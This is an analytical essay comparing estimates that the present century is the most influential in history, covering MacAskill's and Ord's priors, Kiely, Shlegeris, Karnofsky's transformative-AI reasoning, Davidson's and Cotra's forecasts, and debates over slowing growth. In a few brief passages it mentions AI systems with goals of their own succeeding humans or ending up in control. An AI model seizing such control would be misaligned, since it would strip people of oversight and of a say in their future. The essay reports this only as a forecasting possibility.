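MacAskill thought it would be extraordinary if almost everything about the fate of the universe were decided at one moment, roughly now, and hardly anyone had noticed. When a method of setting priors makes this seem ordinary, he wrote, "I feel like a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat". He then raised several technical objections.

One is that Ord's probabilities do not add up. Suppose you are the first person ever to live and you know that there will be exactly three people. Laplace's rule gives you a ½ chance of being the most influential. If you are not, the second person has a ⅓ chance, and if neither of you is, the third has a ¼ chance. The total is

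½ + (½ × ⅓) + (½ × ⅔ × ¼) = ¾

But one of the three must be the most influential, so their probabilities should add up to 1. For the same reason, under this rule the first person would believe they had a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew billions of people would follow.

The missing quarter shows that Ord and MacAskill were assigning probabilities to different things. A ¾ probability that a lock-in has happened by the end of three periods is sensible, since there may not have been one. But some period has to be the most influential, so the probabilities for that must add up to 1. One commenter illustrated the difference by comparing the first year in which anyone was named Steve with the year that had the most Steves. First occurrences should cluster early in history, but there is much less reason to expect this of maximums. Ord's prior suits questions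 about first occurrences, and MacAskill's suits questions about maximums.

Ord replied that he would not use his rule for strength or beauty in a population of known size, but would use it if the population's size were radically unknown or if the event, once it happened, could not happen again. Extinction and permanent lock-in meet the second condition. If humanity ended next century, it would hardly be surprising for that century or this one to be the most influential.

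This connects the two questions, but loosely. Ord acknowledged that people must also be able to affect the event. MacAskill thought that even if a lock-in were likely soon, it might be that only later people could affect it, perhaps because they understood it better. So 5 per cent is the chance of a decisive event this century, and the chance that this is the most influential century should be somewhat lower. For example, if people had an even chance of being able to affect such an event, it would contribute only 2.5 per cent to that probability.

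MacAskill also objected that the answer depends on when one starts counting, which could be the origin of *Homo sapiens*, the origin of mammals, the beginning of civilisation or the industrial revolution. If one counts centuries from the start of farming, about 10,000 years ago, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 102 instead of 1 in 2,002. Ord accepted that this was a problem, but pointed out that it matters much less when one counts people instead of centuries, because early populations were so small that including or excluding those millennia barely changes the total.

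The remaining objection is that the rule can be applied to too many hypotheses. MacAskill imagined separate lock-ins of hedonistic utilitarian, preference utilitarian, Kantian and fascist values. None of these has happened, so the rule gives each the same probability as a lock-in of any kind. At 5 per cent each, the four add up to 20 per cent, yet the rule gives only 5 per cent to a lock-in of any kind, which includes all four. With a long enough list, some lock-in this century becomes almost certain.

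Ord's solution was to judge first, for each type of event, how long one would have expected to wait for an even chance of its happening. The rule then only updates this judgement as time passes without the event. That removes the contradiction, but the 5 per cent no longer comes from the rule alone.

Ord's own objection was that MacAskill's method proves too much. If it makes this century astronomically unlikely to be the decisive one, it also rules out extinction or permanent lock-in over the next hundred years, regardless of the evidence about particular dangers. Yet the assumption behind MacAskill's original figure, a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, is compatible with a 50 per cent chance of extinction in the next century. Ord compared this to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who tells physicists that they need not run an experiment because a principle about counting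 observers has already settled the result. The objection weakens MacAskill's original claim more than the narrower one he adopted afterwards, which already assumes that a vast future lies ahead.

### An event that should already have happened

Another commenter asked Ord what probability his prior gave to the most influential century being in the past, and he answered "Quite high". Under Laplace's rule, the chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the event is only 1 in 2,001. Ord said this "reflects poorly on the prior", but he didn't think it was quite enough to rule the prior out.

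His original comment had made this harder to see by describing the prior as giving equal chances to each order of magnitude of time, such as centuries 1 to 10 and centuries 10 to 100. That is true only if one assumes at the start of each period that the event has not yet happened. Without that assumption, Laplace's rule puts 91 per cent of the probability in the first 10 centuries, 8 per cent in the next 90 and 0.9 per cent in the 900 after that.

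The problem is smaller if we count people and divide human history into 20 periods, each containing a twentieth of everyone who has lived. The chance that all 20 pass without the event is 1 in 21 under Laplace's rule and about 1 in 8 under the Jeffreys prior. Someone could reasonably keep a prior that gave a 1 in 8 chance to what happened.

MacAskill also argued that a person who is unsure which prior is right should spread their belief over several, and that the quiet past should then count heavily against those that predicted an early event. Suppose someone gives equal weight to Laplace's rule and to the view that such events practically never happen. After 20 quiet periods, the weight on Laplace's rule should have fallen from 1 in 2 to 1 in 22. The rule gives the next period a 1 in 22 chance, so the overall probability is about 0.2 per cent. Ord had argued that even a mixture of his prior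 and MacAskill's would give a substantial probability, but he conceded that this assumes mixing them after taking the quiet past into account, which in this example would give 2.3 per cent. He said that mixing them beforehand would "lessen or eliminate" the effect.

His own suggestion, to choose a waiting time for each type of event, involves a similar trade-off. Let T be the number of periods within which one would have expected a 50% chance of the event. A simple version of the prior gives a probability of T/(T + n) that the event has not happened after n periods and, if it hasn't, a probability of 1/(T + n + 1) that it happens in the next one. Laplace's rule is the case where T is 1. The table applies these formulas to the 20 periods of human history.

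| Number of people after which one would have expected an even chance | Chance of no event so far | Chance in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| A twentieth of those who have lived (Laplace's rule) | 4.8 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| As many as have lived | 50 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| 10 times as many | 91 per cent | 0.45 per cent |
| 100 times as many | 99 per cent | 0.05 per cent |

The second row looks like the best defence of Ord's position, because it makes the past unsurprising and still gives a starting probability of more than 2 per cent. But there is no mathematical reason to prefer it to the third row, whose starting probability falls within MacAskill's range of 0.1 to 1 per cent.

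Carl Shulman offered a better explanation for why neither extinction nor lock-in has happened yet. He would spread the chance of either over levels of technology more than over calendar years. The chance would be low while nobody had the means, rise as people approached the ability to destroy civilisation or fix its values permanently, and then fall because the event had probably happened. If civilisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of reaching such a permanent state, it would almost certainly reach one within a million years. Shulman added that the population may grow astronomically, which would leave each person or dollar with a smaller share of influence.

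C. S. Lewis had described something similar in *The Abolition of Man*, in a passage that MacAskill quotes and credits Shulman with finding. Lewis wrote that each generation has power over later ones, but that if one age could make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone after it would be weaker. He imagined this happening in the hundredth century AD.

Shulman argues that we can learn little from 2,000 centuries without a lock-in, since a lock-in was impossible for nearly all of that time. This removes the difficulty that Ord conceded, but it makes the probability depend on a judgement about which technologies make lock-in possible and when they will arrive. The probability is therefore no longer a prior in MacAskill's sense.

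MacAskill called Shulman's points powerful and said he should have included them. He disputed only the claim that a populous later era could not be the most influential. For example, if nobody can steer the distant future until there are computers the size of solar systems, the most influential people will live among enormous numbers of others.

In the chapter, however, MacAskill discusses this argument only in a footnote. He accepts that an annual risk of extinction or lock-in makes earlier centuries more important, but he counts this as part of the rate at which a donor should discount the future, following a model by the economist Philip Trammell. He calls Ord's prior a "red herring" and repeats the objections about start dates, inconsistent hypotheses, arbitrary superlatives and the quiet past. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* objects that Trammell's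 model is a poor reason for leaving the argument out, because the chapter barely uses the model elsewhere.

For a donor deciding whether to save, MacAskill can reasonably account for the argument in a discount rate, and the discount is small. A 5 per cent chance of a decisive event within a century is about 0.05 per cent a year, a hundredth of the 5 per cent return in his example of saving. But the discount rate doesn't answer the argument for anyone estimating the probability that this is the most influential century.

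### Averaging over short and long futures

Mogensen keeps MacAskill's self-sampling assumption but gets a higher starting probability by supposing that nobody knows how many people there will be.

The chapter's hypothesis is that we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people. Mogensen begins by pointing out that anyone who knew this would also know that humanity was going to survive, and so would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. But Parfit thought the hinge of history was a time when reducing that risk was especially urgent. Mogensen suggests removing the conflict by changing the hypothesis to say that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which someone can believe while also thinking that extinction may be close.

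Let N be the number of people who are alive now or still to come, in millions. If N is known to be n, the probability of being among the million most influential of them is 1/n. If N is uncertain, one has to average over its possible values:

probability = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

Here E stands for the expected value. William Kiely found that MacAskill's 2019 calculation mistakenly used 1/E(N), the reciprocal of the expected population, instead of E(1/N). The two can differ greatly because E(N) depends mostly on the scenarios with large populations, while E(1/N) depends mostly on those with small ones.

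Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, N is 7,700, so this possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700 to the average, or about 1 in 77,000. MacAskill's figure for a future of a trillion trillion people was 1 in a million trillion. The possibility of early extinction therefore raises the prior by at least thirteen orders of magnitude.

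The result is still only 1 in 77,000, because the question concerns a million people out of billions, but the effect on the probability for a whole century is much larger. In a spreadsheet he linked in the comments on the 2019 post, Kiely calculated the chance that this century is more influential than any later one. With a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each century and a limit of 1,000 centuries, the chance was 4.65 per cent. With a 10 per cent risk this century and none until the thousandth, it was 10.09 per cent. The probability is always at least as high as the risk of extinction this century, because extinction would leave no later century to be more influential.

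This argument barely raises the probability for someone who also expects a vast future. In Kiely's second case, 10 of the 10.09 percentage points come from the possibility that this century is the last. The possibility of a 1,000-century history contributes the other 0.09 points, and would contribute 0.00009 if that history lasted a million centuries instead. Someone certain that civilisation would last that long would be back at 1 in a million. MacAskill therefore replied to Kiely by narrowing the claim to worlds with a large future.

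Kiely answered that some futures may be short because people failed to make them long. For example, humanity might face a single danger this century and, if it survives, be safe for billions of years. In the worlds where people fail, few people ever live, but the actions of those alive at the time determined whether there would be a vast future. Excluding these worlds because of how they ended would leave out the cases in which greater effort could have changed the outcome.

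Kiely is right about this, provided people could have avoided the danger. But the averaging makes this century very likely to be the most influential one left if humanity dies out, and extremely unlikely to be if humanity survives the same danger. Believers in the time of perils think this century is decisive either way, which the averaging doesn't explain. To support that view, they need a reason to expect early centuries to be special within a long history.

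At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential people so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen argues that this doesn't justify MacAskill's low figure, because donors need to compare themselves only with people who could receive their money, which excludes people in the past. He adds that MacAskill himself thinks people today are more influential than any before them. That claim should also have a low prior by MacAskill's own standard.

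### The surprise of being early

Commenters raised the same doubt about Ord's prior, which makes high influence probable mainly by making a short future probable. Ord noted that his prior closely resembles the astrophysicist Richard Gott's method for predicting how long things will last. Gott's method assumes an x per cent chance that we are in the first x per cent of all the people who will ever live. Since roughly 100 billion people have already lived, this implies an even chance that at most 100 billion more will follow, and about a 1 in 10 trillion chance that the total will reach a trillion trillion.

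Ord replied that the expected number of future people is nevertheless infinite. A future ten times as large is a tenth as probable, so every order of magnitude adds the same amount to the expected value, and the number of orders is unlimited. He thought this protected the case for reducing existential risk, though he warned that it might be fragile. It is fragile, because if the population can't exceed 10^100, the same method gives an expected total of about 20 trillion people, only 200 times as many as have lived so far. The other commenter compared Ord's series to the St Petersburg paradox, a game of chance whose infinite expected payoff also becomes finite if there is any upper limit on the prize.

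One commenter proposed a way to set the prior for a future assumed to be large. It averages over many possible patterns of influence, including level, rising, falling and single-peaked ones, and gives more weight to simpler patterns. The rough result was a 20 per cent chance that the most influential moment was in the past, 1 per cent that it would come in the next ten centuries, and 79 per cent that it would come later. The commenter then adjusted for the fact that causes come before their effects, which favours early times. This raised the chance for the past above 50 per cent and the chance for the next ten centuries to about 2 per cent. That is about 0.2 per cent per century, or at least 0.4 per cent for someone who is sure that the moment hasn't already passed. So assuming a large future doesn't by itself force the prior down to 1 in a million, though this method still puts it far below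 5 per cent.

In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (November 2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that the really surprising thing about our position is how early we are. If humanity has a long future, it is an extraordinary coincidence to be among the first 100 billion people. If a tenth of everyone who has lived so far is alive today, living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as that. Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence for the hinge of history hypothesis should therefore demand nearly as much for the claim that we live near the beginning of a long history.

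Shlegeris thought people should judge whether early times are influential as if they did not know they lived early. He found it quite plausible that early times are influential, because a small population in one place is easy to wipe out, whereas a civilisation spread across space will eventually have parts that can no longer reach or harm one another. Some technologies create a risk of extinction and others might end that risk permanently, so a species that lasts must have acquired the protective ones in time. He did not think these claims needed a Bayes factor in the thousands.

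Shlegeris argued that if MacAskill's reasoning is sound, it mainly implies that we are probably not early at all. Either the future is short, or we are in a simulation, or we are badly confused about our situation. A commenter on the 2019 post had listed similar options and added two more, that we are very lucky or that early people do not have unusual influence. MacAskill prefers the last of these, but he needs a reason to prefer it because, as Shlegeris pointed out, being early is just as improbable as having unusual influence.

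Shlegeris also argued that the same reasoning applies to saving. If money can grow exponentially for thousands of years, the earliest savers have far better opportunities than almost everyone who will ever live. A strong presumption against being exceptional counts equally against our having unusual opportunities to save and to spend. The uniform prior therefore can't favour saving, though this doesn't show that spending is better.

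Another of Shlegeris's criticisms applied only to the original version of MacAskill's 2019 post. For humanity to have a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, a constant extinction risk would have to be about 0.00000009 per cent per century. Shlegeris guessed that MacAskill's real estimate for this century was something like 0.1 per cent, about a million times higher. He later noted that MacAskill's correction had dealt with this.

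### One planet and fast growth

MacAskill accepts that early people may have unusual influence, but he thinks the reasons should be treated as evidence, because building them into the prior would hide them. The chapter gives two reasons, which he thinks are fairly strong: civilisation still occupies a single planet, and economic growth is too fast to continue indefinitely.

Part of the first argument is about how quickly people can communicate. A message to the nearest other solar system would take about four years, and one across the galaxy would take 100,000 years, so once people had settled the stars, no individual or group could influence civilisation as a whole as easily as they can now. But this advantage could last a very long time. If people settled only the solar system, they would still be close enough together for one group to influence the rest, because light takes only about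 an hour to cross the entire asteroid belt.

The argument from growth has a more definite time limit, since growth at anything like today's rate must end within 10,000 years. MacAskill explains that fast growth might matter because, if the future depends on how people handle a few crucial inventions, they are more likely to make one while inventing things quickly. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, splitting that chance evenly over those 100 centuries gives each century 0.1 per cent.

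This is a hundred times MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000, and it rests on one informal argument. MacAskill doubted that informal arguments for lock-in or the time of perils could deserve much more weight than a single good trial, but he doesn't explain why an informal argument about growth should deserve so much more.

The even split is also the least favourable one for the present. The 10,000 years are an upper limit on how long fast growth can last, and MacAskill expects it to end much sooner. In arguing that people may stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, he describes the rapid growth of the last 250 years as an anomaly. He cites evidence that growth in the leading economies is already slowing, and a forecast that population decline could bring it to zero or below by the end of the century. A slowdown weakens the single-planet argument for this century being special, because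 many later centuries will share its advantage, but it strengthens the argument from growth. If fast growth began 250 years ago and ends around 2100, dividing the same 10 per cent among those three and a half or so centuries gives this one nearly 3 per cent.

Growth might instead continue for a long time at a declining rate. It then makes more sense to divide the 10 per cent among centuries in proportion to how much growth each contains, since MacAskill's argument is about the pace of invention. At the present world rate of about 3.5 per cent a year, the economy grows about 31-fold in a century, or one and a half orders of magnitude. If 15 orders of magnitude remain before growth stops, a century at that rate contains a tenth of the remaining growth and so gets 1 per cent.

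## The estimate built on AI forecasts: Karnofsky in 2021

MacAskill and Ord started from the length of human history, whereas Karnofsky asked when transformative AI would arrive and what would follow. He made his case in 2021 in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, which summarise hundreds of pages of research on AI, most of it by Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post from August of that year, gives his figure of 15 to 30 per cent. The range consists of two estimates: 15 per cent for a strong sense of "most important century" and 30 per cent for a weaker one.

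### Two senses of "most important"

The technology is AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky calls it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) and counts it as transformative AI.

Karnofsky sets out both senses in *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of his Cold Takes series. In the weaker sense, this is the most important century for humanity, because humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events and people now have the best chance humans will ever get to shape what comes next. Their successors might be AI systems with goals of their own, or digital people, which are simulations of human minds run on computers. Digital people could copy themselves and work much faster than humans, so the first ones, and the virtual conditions they live in, could have lasting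 effects. Some later century might still matter more to the successors. Karnofsky compares this to chimpanzees, whose most important century may have been one in which humans were emerging.

In the stronger sense, "the most important century" means the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. That would be true of this century if the successors locked in their values across the galaxy and enough of that happened this century.

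Karnofsky recognised that earlier generations also affected the transition, but he thought their actions had far more chaotic and unpredictable effects than actions taken close to it. This makes his view closer to MacAskill's concept of influentialness, though he doesn't measure influence per unit of resources.

### From AI dates to 15 and 30 per cent

The estimate has three steps, each of which assumes that the one before has happened:

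- Transformative AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.
- If it arrives, there is at least a 50 per cent chance that humans soon cease to be the main force in world events.
- If that happens, there is at least a 50 per cent chance that whatever replaces them will be able to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years.

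The first two steps give the weaker sense a probability of ⅔ × ½ = ⅓. Including the third gives the stronger sense a probability of ⅔ × ½ × ½ = ⅙. Karnofsky rounds these down slightly to 30 and 15 per cent. The table applies the same multiplication to his earlier dates, assuming that the probabilities of the second and third steps don't depend on when the AI arrives.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
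|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | more than 10 per cent | about 50 per cent | about 67 per cent |
| Most important century for humanity | more than 5 per cent | about 25 per cent | about 33 per cent |
| Most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy | more than 2.5 per cent | about 12.5 per cent | about 17 per cent |

Three-quarters of each final figure therefore comes from the possibility that transformative AI arrives by 2060.

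Karnofsky supported his dates with several reports but had nothing comparable for the two 50 per cent figures, which he described as rough indications. His argument for the second step is that AI or digital people would restore a feedback loop in which more minds have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output is used to create more minds. He illustrates this with an economy of 100 people who produce 100 units of resources a year, can make one copy of a person for every 10 units, and have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5 per cent in the first year. Output grows slowly at first and then exceeds the largest number his spreadsheet can handle. When he lets the population grow at a steady exponential rate instead, output stays within the spreadsheet's limit for about 1,000 years.

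For the third step, he argued that advanced technology could remove many of the things that now make societies unstable, including ageing, death and natural disasters. The designers of a virtual world could make it reset itself whenever its inhabitants began to change their religion or their rulers. He thought military competition was the most likely source of change to remain, but even that might end predictably, with the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings populating most of the galaxy. People might also deliberately preserve freedom and diversity. In that case, he would still call this century the most important if it was when people prevented the other two outcomes. He admitted that this was one of the less developed parts of the series and that he was far from confident in it.

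The third step also falls short of the stronger sense. A civilisation that can lock in its values may choose not to, or may do so in a later century, and people alive today may be unable to affect which values it chooses. Karnofsky's "at least" leaves some room for this, but he doesn't say how much.

These later steps account for much of the disagreement with MacAskill. He puts the chance of another growth revolution at about 10 per cent and the chance that the hinge of history hypothesis is true at no more than 1 per cent, which implies that a growth revolution would make the hypothesis true at most one time in ten. Karnofsky's equivalent figures are one in two and one in four. MacAskill's definition may explain some of the difference, but even if the two had agreed completely about AI timelines, they could still have reached quite different estimates.

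### The burden of proof

Karnofsky wrote that the argument from a low prior was close to his biggest past doubt about the hypothesis. In his version, humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years (500 to 50,000 centuries), depending on the definition of "human". If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, so the prior for any one of them is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as he thinks it might, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

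He replies that this treats the present as an average century, which it clearly isn't. Like Shlegeris, he stresses how early we live if civilisation has a long future. He adds that for most of the past there were very few people and almost no technology to build on, while the 10,000 years since civilisation began were enough to produce computers and spacecraft. So he asks instead when people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. He thinks it reasonable to expect this within the next 100,000 years, or 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance. A 10 per cent chance of it within the next 10,000 years, or 100 centuries, gives the same result.

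This figure is the bottom of MacAskill's own range, so he has little reason to object to it. Before considering AI, the most sceptical and the least sceptical author start from about the same estimate.

Karnofsky said this left a gap of about a hundredfold between the prior and his estimate, so there was still a burden of proof. The gap is somewhat larger, because going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6 takes a Bayes factor of about 200, twice the level that MacAskill treats as decisive.

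Besides the limit on how long fast growth can last, Karnofsky notes that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that science may have advanced more in the last five centuries than in the rest of history. He adds that people began trying to build AI less than a century ago. He doesn't give any of these points a Bayes factor, and most of them are open to MacAskill's objection that they support the next few centuries about as well as this one.

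The short history of AI matters more, because it supports a separate prior for the technology. One of the Open Philanthropy reports gives human-level AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 without considering how AI works. If Karnofsky's other two steps are right, the stronger sense has a starting probability of 0.2 × ½ × ½ = 5 per cent, the same as Ord's higher figure. Getting from there to 1 in 6 requires a Bayes factor of only about 4. This starting point closes most of the hundredfold gap without evidence from actual AI systems, but only for someone who already accepts that transformative AI would have a one in four chance of making this the most important century.

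Karnofsky also considered whether the history of exaggerated claims about AI should count against new forecasts. He relied on an Open Philanthropy review, which found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers often overstated it. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. He concluded that there had been one period of excessive forecasts, not the long series that critics describe.

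Karnofsky's more general complaint is that some sceptical rules would reliably lead people to deny that they live in the most important century even if they do. Lewis had made much the same point against MacAskill. This is a good objection to a prior so low that no realistic evidence could overcome it, but a weaker one to a prior of 1 in 1,000, which Karnofsky himself thought the evidence could overcome.

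### A prior for AI

Karnofsky based his dates on reports from 2020 and 2021 and an expert survey from 2016. These sources explain how he reached his estimate, but as forecasts they are now of historical interest, since most forecasters have moved to earlier dates.

The 20 per cent figure comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Since then, this person has learned only how much effort was going into the field and that nobody had yet built artificial general intelligence that costs no more than human work.

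Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession, counting each year as a trial. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about 20 per cent by 2036. But it also implies that someone in 1956 should have given the new field an even chance of succeeding within a year. Davidson replaces that even chance with a much lower one, which he chooses by considering broad categories such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favours a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central choice. The chance of success in the next year, after n years of failure, is then

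1/(300 + n)

This was 1 in 364 after 64 years, which adds up to about 4 per cent by 2036.

The method closely resembles Ord's suggestion of choosing a waiting time for each type of event and updating it as time passes. It also deals with the difficulty Ord conceded about an event that should already have happened. Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 65 chance of getting through 64 years without success, while Davidson's central choice gives an 82 per cent chance. However, the answer depends heavily on the choice of 1 in 300, which Davidson calls highly subjective.

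Counting years ignores how enormously AI research has grown, so Davidson also counts effort in two other ways. A trial is a given percentage increase in the total work researchers have done in the first version, and in the computing power used for the largest AI systems in the second. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, so the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4 per cent to 8 per cent in the first version and 15 per cent in the second. He then averages the three versions, giving each a starting weight of 30 per cent and leaving 10 per cent for the possibility that nobody can ever build such a system, and reduces the weight of the versions that made success by 2020 more likely. The result is an 8 per cent chance by 2036 (plausible range 1 to 18 per cent) and a 20 per cent chance by 2100 (5 to 35 per cent). Karnofsky also quotes a figure of about 13 per cent by 2060.

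Karnofsky described these probabilities as lower than his own, "but not much lower". This is fair for 2036, but his figure for 2060 is almost four times Davidson's. Moving from Davidson's 20 per cent for 2100 to Karnofsky's two-thirds requires a Bayes factor of 8, which has to come from evidence about AI itself.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still treats Davidson's method as a useful check on more detailed models, which may all share the same errors. It places the method's central estimates around the middle of the century or earlier. That doesn't match Davidson's overall figures, since even his high-end estimate gives only a 35 per cent chance of AGI by 2100.

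### Biological anchors

Most of that further evidence came from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, on what she called biological anchors. Developers train AI models by something like trial and error on a huge scale, and training costs more when the model is larger or each attempt at the task takes longer. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model as large as the human brain to do the hardest things that people do. Her forecast date was when someone could afford that training, which she estimated by projecting the falling price of computing, the improving efficiency of algorithms, and the growing amounts that developers would be willing to spend.

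Cotra didn't know how much computation the training would need, so she spread her probability over several possibilities. The most demanding was that it would have to repeat the work of evolution, using as many computations as the brains of all animals in history. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky reports her results as a more than 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2055 and about 80 per cent by 2100. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth gives her estimate as about 50 per cent by 2050, and says she meant AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year.

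The report was the main influence on Karnofsky's dates, even though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of it. Cotra's calculation assumes that developers will use brute-force training and that computing power is the main obstacle. Karnofsky thought both assumptions were probably wrong. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he explained that he used the report to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend. Cotra projected that developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on very demanding tasks by 2060, and to repeat evolution by 2100. Karnofsky would therefore be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and significantly surprised if it had not by 2100.

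On most subjects, Karnofsky equates mild surprise with a probability of 60 to 65 per cent. Here he reduced it to 50 per cent because he thought extraordinary forecasts carried some burden of proof, a subject to which he devoted a whole post. The reduction divides the odds by less than 2, so it made little difference to his dates.

Karnofsky could sympathise with anyone who put the probability of transformative AI by 2060 between 25 and 75 per cent. For 2100, he found nothing below one-third reasonable. In *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), a message the economist Tyler Cowen published on Marginal Revolution, Karnofsky said he knew of almost no specific arguments for a date after 2100. Even with one-third as the first step, his chain gives 17 per cent for the weaker sense and 8 per cent for the stronger, both well above MacAskill's estimate.

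### Surveys and economic growth

Karnofsky read the survey as implying that AI researchers saw about a 20 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2036, 50 per cent by 2060 and 70 per cent by 2100. These figures are close to his own, but he noticed signs that the researchers had not thought very hard about the question. A minority who answered a slightly different version of it gave much later dates.

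Later results also suggest that the researchers' opinions were unstable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares answers from 2016 and 2019. In the main samples, the year by which researchers saw an even chance of human-level AI moved only from 2058 to 2060, but in a separate panel it moved from 2062 to 2076, even though AI was improving quickly at the time.

Karnofsky used two further reports to answer the objection that the world economy never changes as fast as transformative AI would require. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, by David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, fits a model to thousands of years of economic data. In the model, a larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, which make the economy larger, so each doubling tends to take less time than the last. If doublings took 100 years, then 50, then 25 and so on, the economy would double infinitely many times within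 200 years. Actual growth would hit physical limits first, but the model projects that growth will explode sometime between 2043 and 2065.

Roodman warned that his model could not fully accommodate an event as sudden as the industrial revolution, and that its projection only made an upswing in the next century more plausible. In the other report, Davidson examined whether growth could exceed 30 per cent a year by 2100. He concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible, and that economics gave no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. Neither report gave a probability for Karnofsky's first step.

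| Source | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's prior | 8 per cent | 13 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Cotra's biological anchors | more than 10 per cent | 50 per cent (2055) | 80 per cent |
| Survey of AI researchers | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Karnofsky | more than 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 67 per cent |

Some economic historians doubt that growth accelerated smoothly, and instead see a few separate periods, each with its own growth rate. Karnofsky thought this view would weaken his case without overturning it. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson had extrapolated from such periods and found that the economy might enter a new one within the next century, in which it would double every two weeks or less.

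### The objection from slowing growth

The writer Magnus Vinding objected in the comments on Karnofsky's post that recent history points to a slowdown. He had already collected evidence for this in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (Vinding, 2021). Most economists expected growth to keep declining, and scientific progress seemed to be getting harder. The fastest supercomputers had been improving more slowly since about 2013. Many machines were also close to their physical limits. Electric motors, for example, are already about 90 per cent efficient. He also noted that Roodman's model had predicted faster growth since 1980 than occurred, and that its fit was getting worse.

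In the comments he put most emphasis on how growth changes each time the economy doubles. The world economy had doubled three times since 1965, yet annual growth had fallen from about 6 per cent to about 3 per cent. As far as he could tell, three doublings had always brought faster growth until then, apart from rare fluctuations. He suggested that growth may have peaked for good in the middle of the twentieth century. He later plotted growth against doublings in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, using World Bank figures from 1960 onwards and the economist Brad DeLong's estimates for earlier periods.

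Measuring by doublings makes this objection stronger than the familiar one that growth has slowed since the 1960s. In Roodman's model, the size of the economy drives the acceleration, so three doublings without any acceleration are stronger evidence against the model than a few slow decades would be.

Karnofsky strongly agreed that the slowdown mattered, but said that he and the reports had taken it into account. The growth models already assume that new ideas become harder to find, and he had argued only that the past makes a growth explosion plausible, not that it strongly implies one. Without diminishing returns and the slowdown, he would have written a very different series. From economic trends alone, he would put the chance of an explosion this century at perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. Evidence about AI raised his estimate to somewhat above 50 per cent.

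Vinding then asked why anyone should expect computer hardware to improve explosively when its progress was slowing. He had also argued that the rapid growth in computing power used for the largest AI training runs seemed to have stopped in 2018, but developers went on to train far larger models. Vinding's economic argument doesn't depend on that claim. Karnofsky's reply shows that he needed evidence from AI research with a Bayes factor of 9 to 19 to go from a probability of between 5 and 10 per cent to even odds. Most of that evidence had to come from Cotra's report, which he trusted only to rule out extreme dates.

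## Who has raised their estimate since 2022, and who has not

MacAskill, who gave the lowest estimate, has changed his mind the most. He now thinks that human-level AI may be only a few years away, and that events this century may determine much of what happens in the very long run. He has not published a probability to replace his earlier 0.1 to 1 per cent. Ord also gives transformative AI an even chance of arriving fairly soon, but he is much less confident about the date. Others doubt that AI will speed up progress as dramatically as MacAskill expects, or that the effects would be as large.

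### MacAskill in 2022

Two works that MacAskill published in 2022 seem to be in tension. In his chapter, he called the hinge of history hypothesis quite unlikely, but in *What We Owe the Future*, a book for general readers, he argued that one set of values might soon come to determine the course of history. *Short summary of What We Owe the Future* repeats the book's example of Confucianism, which was an obscure school of thought until it gained influence under the Han dynasty. It stayed influential for over a thousand years, and values locked in this century could last even longer.

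He expected values to persist in this way, but not technical standards. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had looked for plausible cases of technological lock-in and found almost none. If the usual keyboard layout were bad, people who expected to type for a million years would change it. People rarely have a similar reason to replace their own values.

He also told 80,000 Hours that AI could be one of the most important inventions ever. If it automated research, he said, thousands of years of technological progress might happen within a lifetime, and a single company or country, or the AI systems themselves, might end up in control. So in 2022 he already held much of his later view, and afterwards he mainly changed his mind about how soon this could happen.

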